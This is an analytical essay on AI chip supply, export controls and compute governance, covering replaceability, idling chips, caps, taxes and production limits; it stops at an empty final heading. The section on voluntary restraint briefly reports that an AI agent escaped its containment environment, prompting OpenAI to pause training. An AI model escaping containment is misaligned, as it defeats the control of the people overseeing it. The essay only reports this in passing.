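Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there in the quarter ending 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

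At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. That is consistent with reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. But AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. It may have sold some earlier, or they may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors.

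The stored chips have almost as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and nobody is using them. How much computing power other users lost depends on when Nvidia made the chips. If all 600,000 came from old stock and had no other buyers, other users lost none. If 250,000 were new, other users lost up to 430,000 H100e of B200s. Reselling the chips outside China would recover part of that loss, but Nvidia would need to find buyers who want an older model.

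### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. American controls allowed this in December 2025, according to McGuire. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around its export limits.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s,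 or 330 B200s. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, so a Chinese rival cannot stay below the threshold at one site and remain competitive.

A data centre operator also cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between several linked sites, because BIS adds their capacity together. The rule still applies if an operator switches to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain sales to companies with American headquarters.

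Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the early reports describe the effects companies expect rather than effects already seen. Moonshot AI, a Chinese frontier developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot kept the same methods and model size, a doubled gap would correspond to losing about half its computing power.

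Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed that date. One of the sources partly blamed American developers' better defences against distillation, which predated the rule. The rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let the model match others about three to four times as large. If that is accurate, better methods are making up for part of the shortage.

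The chips that Chinese companies stop renting will stay in use if someone else rents them. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That 7% fall may have other causes, but we would expect it if operators were trying to fill capacity that Chinese customers were leaving.

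If an American frontier developer rents a whole site that Moonshot gives up, world frontier compute stays the same and the American share rises. If the site's operator can only rent it out in small pieces to companies that do no frontier work, world frontier compute falls. Large blocks of chips are still scarce, so frontier developers will probably take most of the big sites, though older or scattered machines may go to smaller companies.

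## Deciding whether to buy, abstain, or buy chips and leave them idle

Suppose an Asian data centre loses its Chinese customers and offers its chips to an American frontier developer that worries about the pace of AI. The developer can rent the chips and use them, leave them for someone else, or rent them and switch them off. It has the same three options when it considers ordering new chips.

The table shows how each option for a new order of 100,000 chips would change total frontier compute relative to abstaining, assuming rival frontier developers would have used 60% of the displaced chips (*f* = 0.6).

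| Choice | Supply barely responds (*a* = 0.1) | Supply responds strongly (*a* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and use | +46,000 | +76,000 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and leave idle | −54,000 | −24,000 |

When supply barely responds, using the chips adds less to the frontier and idling them removes more.

### The replaceability argument

Developers who worry about AI but buy chips anyway often reason that if they do not buy them, a less careful developer will. The argument has four premises:

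1. Factories will make the chips whether or not we order them. This requires *a* to be close to 0.
2. Other frontier developers will get the chips we leave. This requires *f* to be close to 1.
3. Those developers are less careful than we are.
4. Moving chips from them to us reduces the total risk, even after counting the side effects of our purchase.

The last two premises are about how developers behave, so no value of *a* or *f* can establish them. The first two together determine the share of the order that rivals would otherwise have had, *f*(1 − *a*). For a large order due within a year, a reasonable range is 0 to 0.2 for *a* and 0.4 to 0.8 for *f*, which puts that share between 0.32 and 0.8. If *a* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, the share is 0.54. The argument is then about half right, because 54,000 of 100,000 chips would otherwise have gone to rivals and the other 46,000 are a net addition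 to the frontier.

A very careful buyer might still reduce risk by buying. Suppose risk is proportional to frontier compute, and each chip creates *k* times as much risk in the buyer's hands as in a rival's. Buying then reduces total risk if *k* is less than *f*(1 − *a*).

| Purchase | *a* | *f* | Buying reduces risk if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that a rival would otherwise rent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
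| New chips due in a year, with rivals next in the queue | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New chips due in a year, middle estimate | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| New chips due in a year, mostly taken from other users | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Prepaid order for chips due in five years | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Leasing an existing site is justified if the buyer is slightly more careful than the rival, but a prepaid order that leads to new factories is justified only if the buyer creates less than a quarter of the rival's risk per chip.

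Nobody knows how to measure *k*. It could even be negative for chips that a developer uses only for safety research. Developers also have a motive to underestimate their own *k*. Two rivals can both find the argument convincing, each believing the other is less careful, and at least one of them must be wrong.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) discusses a version of the argument that she attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. It holds that criticism of AI development will mostly discourage careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first". She suspects that people who reason this way treat any economic pressure as if it were unlimited. Penicillin is a counterexample. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of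 Americans a year.

Her point about unlimited pressure applies directly to chips, because a rival may take only half of what a careful developer leaves. The penicillin example is less relevant to an order in 2026, when customers are already waiting for every chip TSMC can make.

### Factories, revenue and rivalry

One objection to the replaceability argument is that much of the order would have gone to advertising companies, small AI firms and other users outside the frontier, which would lower *f*. A low *f* is the main reason the argument fails for some orders due within a year. Defenders of the argument can reply that *f* is higher for large blocks of the newest chips and will probably rise, but that supports an *f* of perhaps 0.8 in 2026 rather than 1.

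Critics also object that buying chips now helps to finance future factories. The direct effect of the money is probably small. Nvidia had enough cash to return $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and TSMC is not short of cash either. A purchase therefore affects later supply mainly if it convinces manufacturers that demand will last, as a long prepaid contract does.

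A developer's borrowing can also make it easier for its rivals to borrow. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investors behind Anthropic's $35 billion TPU financing want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic pays on time, lenders will have evidence that such loans are safe and may offer better terms. But as long as the chip supply limits how much computing power can be built, better loan terms will add little of it.

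The effect on rivals' ambitions is harder to calculate. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 new chips to attract customers, and rivals respond to its success by ordering 50,000 more chips than they had planned. If *a* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, the rivals' extra orders add 23,000 chips to the frontier, raising the total gain from 46,000 to 69,000.

But if the careful developer had turned its customers away, many would have paid a rival, whose success would also have attracted investors. To estimate the net effect, we would need to know how much of the developer's revenue was new spending on AI and how much it won from competitors.

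### The dispute over Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also argues that it needs highly capable models for its safety research, and it hopes rivals will copy its safety practices in a "race to the top".

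Critics on AI safety and effective altruism forums dispute the claim that powerful AI was coming regardless. They say Anthropic's founders used similar reasoning earlier at OpenAI, where they scaled up language models quickly in the hope of making them safe before rivals caught up. Google had invented the transformer but did not sharply increase its investment in language models until ChatGPT appeared. The critics conclude that a safety-minded group helped start the race it later cited as its reason for competing.

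This disagreement is partly about dates. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Few other organisations would have used that many chips for a language model, so *f* was probably low. By 2026 at least five large developers were competing for chips, so it is much more plausible that one of them would take any that Anthropic didn't buy. The critics can accept this and still argue that the early purchases helped to create the competition.

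Some critics go further and argue that if the leading laboratories closed, others would not simply replace them. The founders pursued general AI when it was unfashionable and unprofitable, so few people were ready to take their place. This argument is stronger for the early years than for 2026, when investors will finance almost any credible frontier developer.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic prompted a similar debate. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to train and run models on Amazon's chips. Critics thought the partnership would intensify the AI race. Defenders replied that Amazon could have backed another company, which could have hired researchers from the leading laboratories. The critics suggested that alternatives such as xAI and Inflection had grown partly because Anthropic's split from OpenAI intensified the competition. Defenders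 thought ChatGPT would probably have prompted those companies to start anyway, though perhaps with less money at first.

The partnership gave Anthropic a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Amazon and Anthropic had built two data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026, perhaps half of all the Trainium2 chips in use. At the conversion rate in Epoch AI's chip data, the 1.3 million chips supply about 880,000 H100e. One of the two data centres, in New Carlisle, became the world's largest AI data centre in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

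Amazon might have made far fewer Trainium2 chips without Anthropic, but other designers could then have used the memory and packaging. With *a* at 0.1, the two sites added about 560,000 H100e to frontier compute if *f* was 0.4, or about 170,000 if *f* was 0.9. The gain would be smaller if the memory had otherwise gone into faster chips. Electricity was often the limit in 2024 and 2025, so the gain also depends on whether another frontier developer would have used the power at those sites.

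Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. These figures do not settle the dispute, because Anthropic's spending would look the same whether it was paying for extra chips or outbidding OpenAI for existing ones.

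A new order by Anthropic in late 2026 would keep many chips from rivals, as its defenders believe, but would also add substantially to frontier compute, as its critics believe. The larger disagreement is over two questions that can't be answered from chip data: whether Anthropic's existence sped up the whole industry, and whether its safety work justifies that.

### Investors and funders

An investor also has to ask whether someone else would have provided the money. If a funder puts $1 billion into a careful developer, and other investors would have supplied $800 million of it, the funder adds only $200 million. That buys systems with about 5,700 H100e at roughly the price in Anthropic's TPU financing. With *a* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.6, frontier compute grows by about 2,600 H100e.

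A funder's influence per dollar was probably greater in 2021, when fewer people were willing to back a new frontier developer. An early investment can also attract others, so a company's first investor may be responsible for more compute than its own money could buy.

### Harstad's proposal to buy coal

Grace lists buying compute and regulating its production and trade among ways to slow AI. The best-known economic argument for buying something so that it goes unused comes from climate policy.

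In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, the economist Bård Harstad (2012) considers a group of countries that wants to limit emissions while other countries do not. If the group burns less fuel, the world price falls and the others burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere "leakage", and most estimates put it at 5 to 25% of the group's reduction.

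Harstad's solution is for the group to buy foreign fuel deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them in the ground. The owners will sell these deposits cheaply because they would make little from mining them. If coal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $95 to extract, the owner makes only $5 a tonne, so the group can buy the right to mine it for slightly more than that. This is a good bargain if burning a tonne does $30 of harm to the group.

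The purchases also stop leakage. When the group mines one tonne less, other countries normally replace part of it. In Harstad's model, the part they replace is

*S*′ / (*S*′ − *D*′)

*S*′ is the change in the other countries' supply when the price rises by a dollar, and *D*′ is the change in their demand, which is negative. The ratio is the same kind as *a*, but it uses changes in quantity instead of percentages. Once the group owns every deposit that a slightly higher price would make profitable, *S*′ is zero, so the group can cut its own mining without causing other countries to mine more. Harstad proves that this produces the best outcome for the world as a whole, even though some countries never join the group.

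He also lists ways the scheme could fail. Higher fuel prices encourage countries to search for new deposits and find cheaper ways to mine known ones. A government may also sell a deposit and later nationalise it, so he suggests the group could lease deposits instead.

### Why finished chips are different

*The Stockpile Solution*, a blog post, proposes that a government buy fuel that has already been produced and store it forever. The post treats this as Harstad's idea but omits the step that stops leakage. In the post's example, the government would pay $100 a tonne instead of $5, and mine owners could use the money to mine more coal. Buying finished AI chips and leaving them idle has the same weakness, because the makers get the full price and can still produce more.

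Chips are also less scarce in the long run than coal deposits, because TSMC can make more of them. If a buyer's orders lead TSMC to build a factory, buying chips and leaving them idle can eventually increase the compute in use. Suppose a buyer idles 100,000 chips a year for three years and then stops buying. With *a* at 0.1, other users lose 270,000 chips. If the orders also lead to a factory that makes 60,000 extra chips a year from the fourth year, other users recover the whole loss four and a half years after the extra production starts.

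Leaving a chip idle soon matters less because newer chips add so much more computing power, whereas leaving coal underground for a century avoids its full emissions. Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 1% of one year's output equals only 0.4% of the next year's and 0.16% of the year after that.

The chips also lose resale value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that used chips sell for too little to justify the five- or six-year working lives that companies assume in their accounts. It predicted that once newer chips were plentiful, H100s in data centres short of power would not be worth running at any rent. But H100 rents rose in 2026, which suggests that old chips are keeping their value longer than the paper implied. A buyer that left its chips idle could therefore recover some of its money by selling them,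 but the chips would then go into use.

The scheme also depends on the buyer keeping its promise to leave the chips idle. A developer could start using them if a rival pulled ahead, and if it went bankrupt, its creditors could sell them. The developer might not get the chips at all, because TSMC checks whether its customers' data centres are ready before it accepts their forecasts.

### The cost of idling 1% of a year's output

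We can estimate the cost from Nvidia's sales. Its data centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July (Nvidia, 2026) and $107.6 billion in the next quarter. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after that, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres account for about 93% of revenue throughout, they will bring in roughly $390 billion in the fiscal year from February 2026 to January 2027.

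Computing products made up about 84% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the first three quarters of the previous fiscal year, according to figures from Epoch AI, with networking equipment making up the rest. The same share of current revenue would be about $330 billion a year. Nvidia supplies at least 60% of the world's AI computing power, so the industry's annual output is worth up to $550 billion at Nvidia's prices. Buying 1% of that output and leaving it idle would cost up to about $5.5 billion a year.

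Chip designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, 1% of that year's output would be about 330,000 H100e, slightly more than Colossus 1. The table shows the effect of leaving all of these chips idle, with *f* at 0.6.

| Effect | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra production (H100e) | 33,000 | 198,000 |
| Compute that other users lose (H100e) | 297,000 | 132,000 |
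| Part of that loss borne by frontier developers (H100e) | 178,000 | 79,000 |
| Cost per H100e kept from frontier developers | $31,000 | $69,000 |
| Delay to the growth of total AI compute | about 2 days | about 1 day |

The delay is short because designers would be selling around 140,000 H100e a day by the end of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's quarterly TPU shipments rose by about 1 million H100e between the second and third quarters of 2026. That increase is three times what the $5.5 billion would remove.

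Buying and idling 1% of chips every year would also become more expensive. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and if the industry's sales keep doubling every year, three years of idling would cost about $38 billion. With *a* at 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, buying 1% of output would also raise the price of all chips by about 0.9%, so other customers would pay chipmakers roughly $5 billion more a year.

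The $5.5 billion figure leaves out some costs and may overstate others. A buyer who leaves chips idle does not need a data centre, but Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in complete racks, which cost more than the chips alone. Older chips such as the H200 might be cheaper individually, but at $27,000 each, H200s cost more per unit of computing power.

Harstad's logic would favour buying the machines that make chips instead. The lithography machines that print advanced chips cost about $340 million each, so $5.5 billion would buy 16, roughly a quarter of what ASML can make in 2026. Those 16 machines could make enough chips each year for more than 4 gigawatts of data centres. But leaving them idle would reduce chip output only once a shortage of them was limiting production, which may not happen until 2028 or 2029, and the higher demand would encourage ASML to expand faster. Chipmakers and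 governments would probably also try to block the purchase.

### Making the decision

A buyer can work through four questions:

1. Do the chips already exist? If they do, *a* is 0, and the main task is to find out who would use them next. If the order is for new chips, find out what the factory would otherwise have made.
2. When will the chips arrive, and how long do their effects matter? Use the values of *a* and *f* for that period. A buyer that cares about the next year can largely ignore new factories, but one that cares about 2031 cannot.
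3. Is the buyer careful enough? Compare its risk per chip with *f*(1 − *a*), preferably using an outsider's judgement of how careful it is.
4. What does the calculation leave out? Consider whether the purchase would provoke rivals, attract new investors or make important safety work possible.

| Choice | Facts that favour it | Facts that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and use | The chips exist or will arrive soon, and a less careful frontier developer is next in line | The next user is outside the frontier, the order would lead to a new factory, or the buyer is no more careful than its rivals |
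| Abstain | The order would mostly add production or take chips from users outside the frontier | A less careful rival would take nearly all the chips, and factories would make them anyway |
| Buy and leave idle | Supply is fixed for the period that matters, and a delay of days at a particular moment is worth billions of dollars | Makers can expand, the buyer may later use or sell the chips, or electricity is the limit |

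If electricity is the limit, the buyer would have to rent a working data centre and switch it off, which would keep its chips and power out of use until the lease ended.

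## Choosing compute controls that limit the total

Buying chips and leaving them idle costs billions of dollars for a delay of a day or two. A government can instead regulate every buyer or every factory without paying for the chips. But many of the rules now under discussion would mostly change who uses the chips or what they use them for. To choose among these rules, lawmakers have to decide whether they want to reduce total AI compute, the amount of compute that frontier developers use, or the size of the largest training run.

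### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), control over compute can help a government know who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence who builds which systems and when (allocation), and make developers follow the rules (enforcement).

Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, and a seller can refuse to supply a buyer. Large data centres are hard to hide, and regulators can measure computing power.

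For visibility, developers could report how much compute they use in training, or an international registry could record who owns each chip. For enforcement, manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can connect, or a risky training run could require approval from several parties. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

A registry does not change how much compute anyone has, although a government may need one to enforce other rules. Three of the four allocation measures can also succeed without changing the total. A government can favour beneficial projects, spread AI development across more countries or set up a joint international project. The fourth measure, changing the overall pace of AI progress, might require less compute.

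### A cap on one developer

Suppose the world has 250 units of AI compute. Four frontier developers hold 25 units each and other users hold 150. Each developer puts half of its compute into its largest training run, so the largest run uses 12.5 units.

A law now caps one developer at 10 units, so it gives up 15. Because chips are scarce, its rivals want those units. If each rival takes 5, frontier compute stays at 100 units and the largest run grows to 15.

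| Rule and response | Units held by each developer | Frontier compute | Other users | Biggest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 150 | 12.5 |
| One developer capped at 10, rivals share the rest | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 100 | 150 | 15 |
| One developer capped at 10, one rival takes the rest | 10, 40, 25, 25 | 100 | 150 | 20 |
| One developer capped at 10, rivals take 60% of the rest | 10, 28, 28, 28 | 94 | 156 | 14 |
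| All four capped at 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 170 | 10 |
| All four capped at 20, and a fifth developer enters | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 150 | 10 |

The world total is 250 units in every row because the chips already exist. If the cap instead stops the developer from ordering 15 units of new chips, it has the same effect as cancelling an order. With *a* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.6, total AI compute is 1.5 units lower and frontier compute is 6.9 units lower.

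Capping the leader's compute can shrink the biggest training run without reducing total frontier compute. Suppose one developer holds 40 units and three rivals hold 20 each, for a total of 100. A cap of 25 on the leader frees 15 units, and if the rivals split them equally, all four developers have 25. If a developer's biggest run uses half its compute, the biggest run overall falls from 20 units to 12.5, while the total stays at 100.

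A developer that holds back voluntarily has a similar problem. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The pause did not bind OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI could still use its chips for other work.

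### A cap on every developer

If the law caps all four developers at 20 units each, they cannot pass chips to one another. Together they release 20 units to advertising companies, smaller AI firms and other users. Frontier compute falls by a fifth, and so does the size of the biggest training run.

A new developer could undo the fall in frontier compute by acquiring the 20 units, as in the last row of the table. A cap on each company therefore limits the biggest run more reliably than it limits the frontier total. To limit both, the law would also have to cap the total or restrict new entrants, which would protect existing developers from competition.

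The cap also weakens future orders. Suppose the world would otherwise add 500 units next year, and the frontier developers would buy 44% of them, about the share the five largest took in 2025. If the caps stay at 20, those developers stop expanding, and manufacturers lose 44% of demand at the old price. The price falls until other users buy more or manufacturers produce less.

With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and |εd| = 1, the price falls by about 41% and production by 5%, because other users buy nearly all the chips the developers no longer want. The fall in production may be smaller than 5% in the first year, because TSMC has customers waiting for wafers and could give them the cancelled capacity. With a supply elasticity of 1, which is more plausible over several years, production falls by about 25%.

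### Limits on how developers use their chips

A government could instead limit the number of operations in a single training run. The developer keeps its chips and uses them to run experiments, serve customers or do several smaller training runs. The largest run shrinks, but total AI compute and frontier compute stay the same.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities R&D, meaning research and training that make its models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, the share used by customers rises from 19% to 51%, and more compute goes to safety research and checks for misuse.

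They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. A developer with 100 units of compute that uses 64 for capabilities R&D would have to cut that to 15. To return to 64 under the cap, it would need about 427 units, which takes about a year if its compute grows fourfold annually. Research compute would then stay about a year behind where it would have been, but it would keep growing just as fast, and could grow faster if the extra customers brought in money for more chips.

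To enforce the cap, companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Dean and Larsen (2026) say in the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that this basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points, a developer that reported 15% research compute, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, which is 40% more.

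SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, contains a similar cap but does not yet give the percentage. From April 2027, the cap would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, say in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that, optimistically, it might gain a year or so.

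They also list ways around the cap. A company could do its research with models below 10²⁵ operations, which the bill exempts. It could choose a way of counting operations that makes its research look smaller. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's models, outside the cap, and the results might reach that developer. Independent checks would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

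### Limits on chip production

A production limit directly reduces total AI compute. Suppose the world has 250 units of compute and is on track to triple that to 750 in a year, but governments make factories cut AI chip output by a fifth. The world then adds 400 units instead of 500 and ends the year with 650, 13% less than it would have had. If the limit stays in place, the stock reaches 750 a little under two months later than it otherwise would.

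Frontier developers may lose much less than the total. With *f* at 0.6, they lose 60 of the 100 missing units. If they outbid everyone else, they lose none, because other users would have bought 280 units that year, enough to absorb the whole loss. The biggest run would then be as large as before. A moderate production limit therefore works better alongside a cap on all frontier developers. The production limit slows growth in the total, and the cap stops the developers from taking the remaining chips.

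Chipmakers might not object to a mild limit. With |εd| = 1, a 20% cut in output raises the market price by 25%, so chipmakers that charge that price earn the same revenue from fewer chips.

### Taxes

A tax on AI chips cuts output only if supply responds to price. Buyers bear the fraction εs/(εs + |εd|) of a small tax, the same ratio as *a*, and sellers bear the rest.

With a 20% tax and |εd| = 1, if the supply elasticity is 0.1, the price buyers pay rises by about 1.8% and they buy about 1.8% fewer chips. Manufacturers accept less money rather than leave their machines idle. If the supply elasticity is 2, the price rises by about 13% and output falls by about 13%. In a shortage, when supply responds little to price, the tax would therefore raise a lot of money but barely reduce compute. It might not affect production at all if chipmakers were charging less than the market price and had customers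 waiting who would pay more.

A tax on frontier use alone would work more like a general cap. It would move chips to other users, but only if it outweighed what frontier developers earn from those chips.

### Public compute for researchers

CNAS wants Congress to increase funding for the National AI Research Resource, and calculates that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the programme receives.

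In a shortage, some of the chips bought for researchers would otherwise have gone to frontier developers. If *a* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, a government order of 100,000 new chips for universities would increase total AI compute by 10,000 chips and reduce frontier compute by 54,000.

The actual programme is far too small to affect the total much. Even with ten times its current funding, it could rent only about 15,000 H100s for a year, less than 0.1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The case for public compute depends on what researchers do with it. If they study AI safety, for example, the work can be beneficial without taking many chips from the frontier.

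### How scarcity helps and hinders control

When AI chips are scarce, restricting particular buyers does less to limit total computing power, because others will buy the chips instead, while restricting production does more, because nobody can quickly replace the lost output.

The industry's concentration also makes a production limit easier to enforce. A government could start counting new AI chips with the records of TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. A company trying to evade the limit would find it hard to set up a hidden alternative, because new factories take so long to build.

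IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute with oil in the Second World War, when the Allies restricted Germany's and Japan's supplies. Advanced AI chip production is more concentrated than oil production was. The paper also argues that efficient software does not make chips less important. DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in performance at about a tenth of the training cost, but developers have used such savings to train larger models and serve more people, and they still want more chips.

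That is good evidence that chips remain valuable, but it does not show that a fixed limit on compute will keep working. A developer that cannot get more chips can still use better algorithms on the ones it has.

### The existing stock and better algorithms

A production limit leaves the existing chips in place. Running at a fifth of their rated speed, the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could have done the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in under two days. Even if production stopped completely, the stock would take years to shrink.

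Better algorithms loosen any limit on the size of a run. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a government that wanted to hold capabilities at the level of a 10²⁶-operation model would have to lower its limit every year:

| Years from now | Limit that allows the same capability (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, the limit would be below the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek's R1 took. A rule that affects a handful of companies today would then apply to many more, and enforcing it would require more monitoring. Algorithms might improve more slowly if developers had fewer chips for experiments, but the limit would still have to fall.

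### Supply outside the agreement

Countries that do not join an agreement can keep making chips. Suppose they make 3 of every 100 units of the world's new AI computing power and members make the other 97. If members cut their output to 20 units, the outsiders' share rises to 13% even if their own output stays at 3. Production outside the agreement therefore matters more when the cut is deep than when it is mild.

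Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits covering only American developers would still slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. This would help only while Chinese developers remained behind. They could also rent or buy some of the chips that American developers gave up, unless export controls prevented it.

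### Who decides who gets chips

Sastry and colleagues list concentrated power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. An agency that decides which companies may have chips could favour its allies or shut out critics of the government. This danger grows as AI does more of the economy's work.

Some people compare AI chips with uranium, which governments already control strictly. Critics reply that uranium has only two main uses, weapons and electricity, so inspectors can watch power stations without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many uses, and telling dangerous uses from harmless ones may require looking at what people do with the chips. Some critics fear that a strict worldwide system could help create a permanent dictatorship, and think this risk may be greater than the risk from AI itself.

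Sastry and colleagues would exempt small amounts of compute, protect users' privacy, review the controls regularly and give companies legal safeguards. These protections are easier to keep when a rule applies only to very large data centres. They become harder to keep as a given capability needs less compute, because a limit that is lowered to keep covering that capability eventually applies to small users.

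### Will markets undo chip policy?

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, argues that chips will go wherever they earn the most. In his view, banning a sale works like a large tax. It changes prices and encourages smuggling or renting through intermediaries, but it does not stop the chips from moving. He compares chip controls to sanctions on Russian oil, which still finds buyers.

He also argues that policies to build chip factories in particular countries come at the wrong time. If AI advances very quickly, the factories that will matter are the ones that already exist. If it advances slowly, countries will gain more from using AI widely than from making the chips.

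Critics of this argument point out that sanctions don't have to be perfect. Russia sold its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025. They add that no oil company has a position like TSMC's or ASML's. Manheim later accepted that chip export controls probably matter, but he remained doubtful about policies on where factories are located.

His argument is strongest against rules that only restrict who may have existing chips. When one developer gives up chips under a cap, its rivals have a strong incentive to take them. A production limit is different because smuggling can't increase the number of chips made. Only more production elsewhere could offset it.

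We can estimate how much more outsiders would produce if the members of an agreement cut their output. Suppose members make 97 units a year and outsiders make 3. A cut of 20 units raises the price by roughly 25% if the price elasticity of demand is −1. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, outsiders make less than 0.1 units more. With an elasticity of 2, which might be possible after many years, they make about 1.7 units more, replacing less than a tenth of the cut. Outsiders could add more if their governments subsidised new factories heavily, as China's does.

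Manheim's point about timing also applies to building factories but not to restricting them. A new factory takes years to add chips, while an order to cut production could reduce the supply of chips to data centres within months. The existing stock of chips would limit the effect of such an order more than the market's response would.

### The limits proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, propose making it illegal to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few households. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a low number because they think a limit that is slightly too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would only inconvenience some researchers.

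At a fifth of their rated speed, eight H100s could perform about 10²³ operations in a year, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ in the table above. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then in a little under four years 10²³ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. Algorithms would probably improve much more slowly under such strict limits, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a ban on building large amounts of computing power would not work forever, so they want to ban research into better algorithms as well.

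An ownership limit would reduce total computing power only if governments also stopped chip production or shut down some of the chips. Otherwise, owners could move their chips to monitored data centres and keep running existing models there. But monitors could stop large training runs, so the size of the largest run and the amount of frontier research would fall sharply if most countries took part.

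### Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

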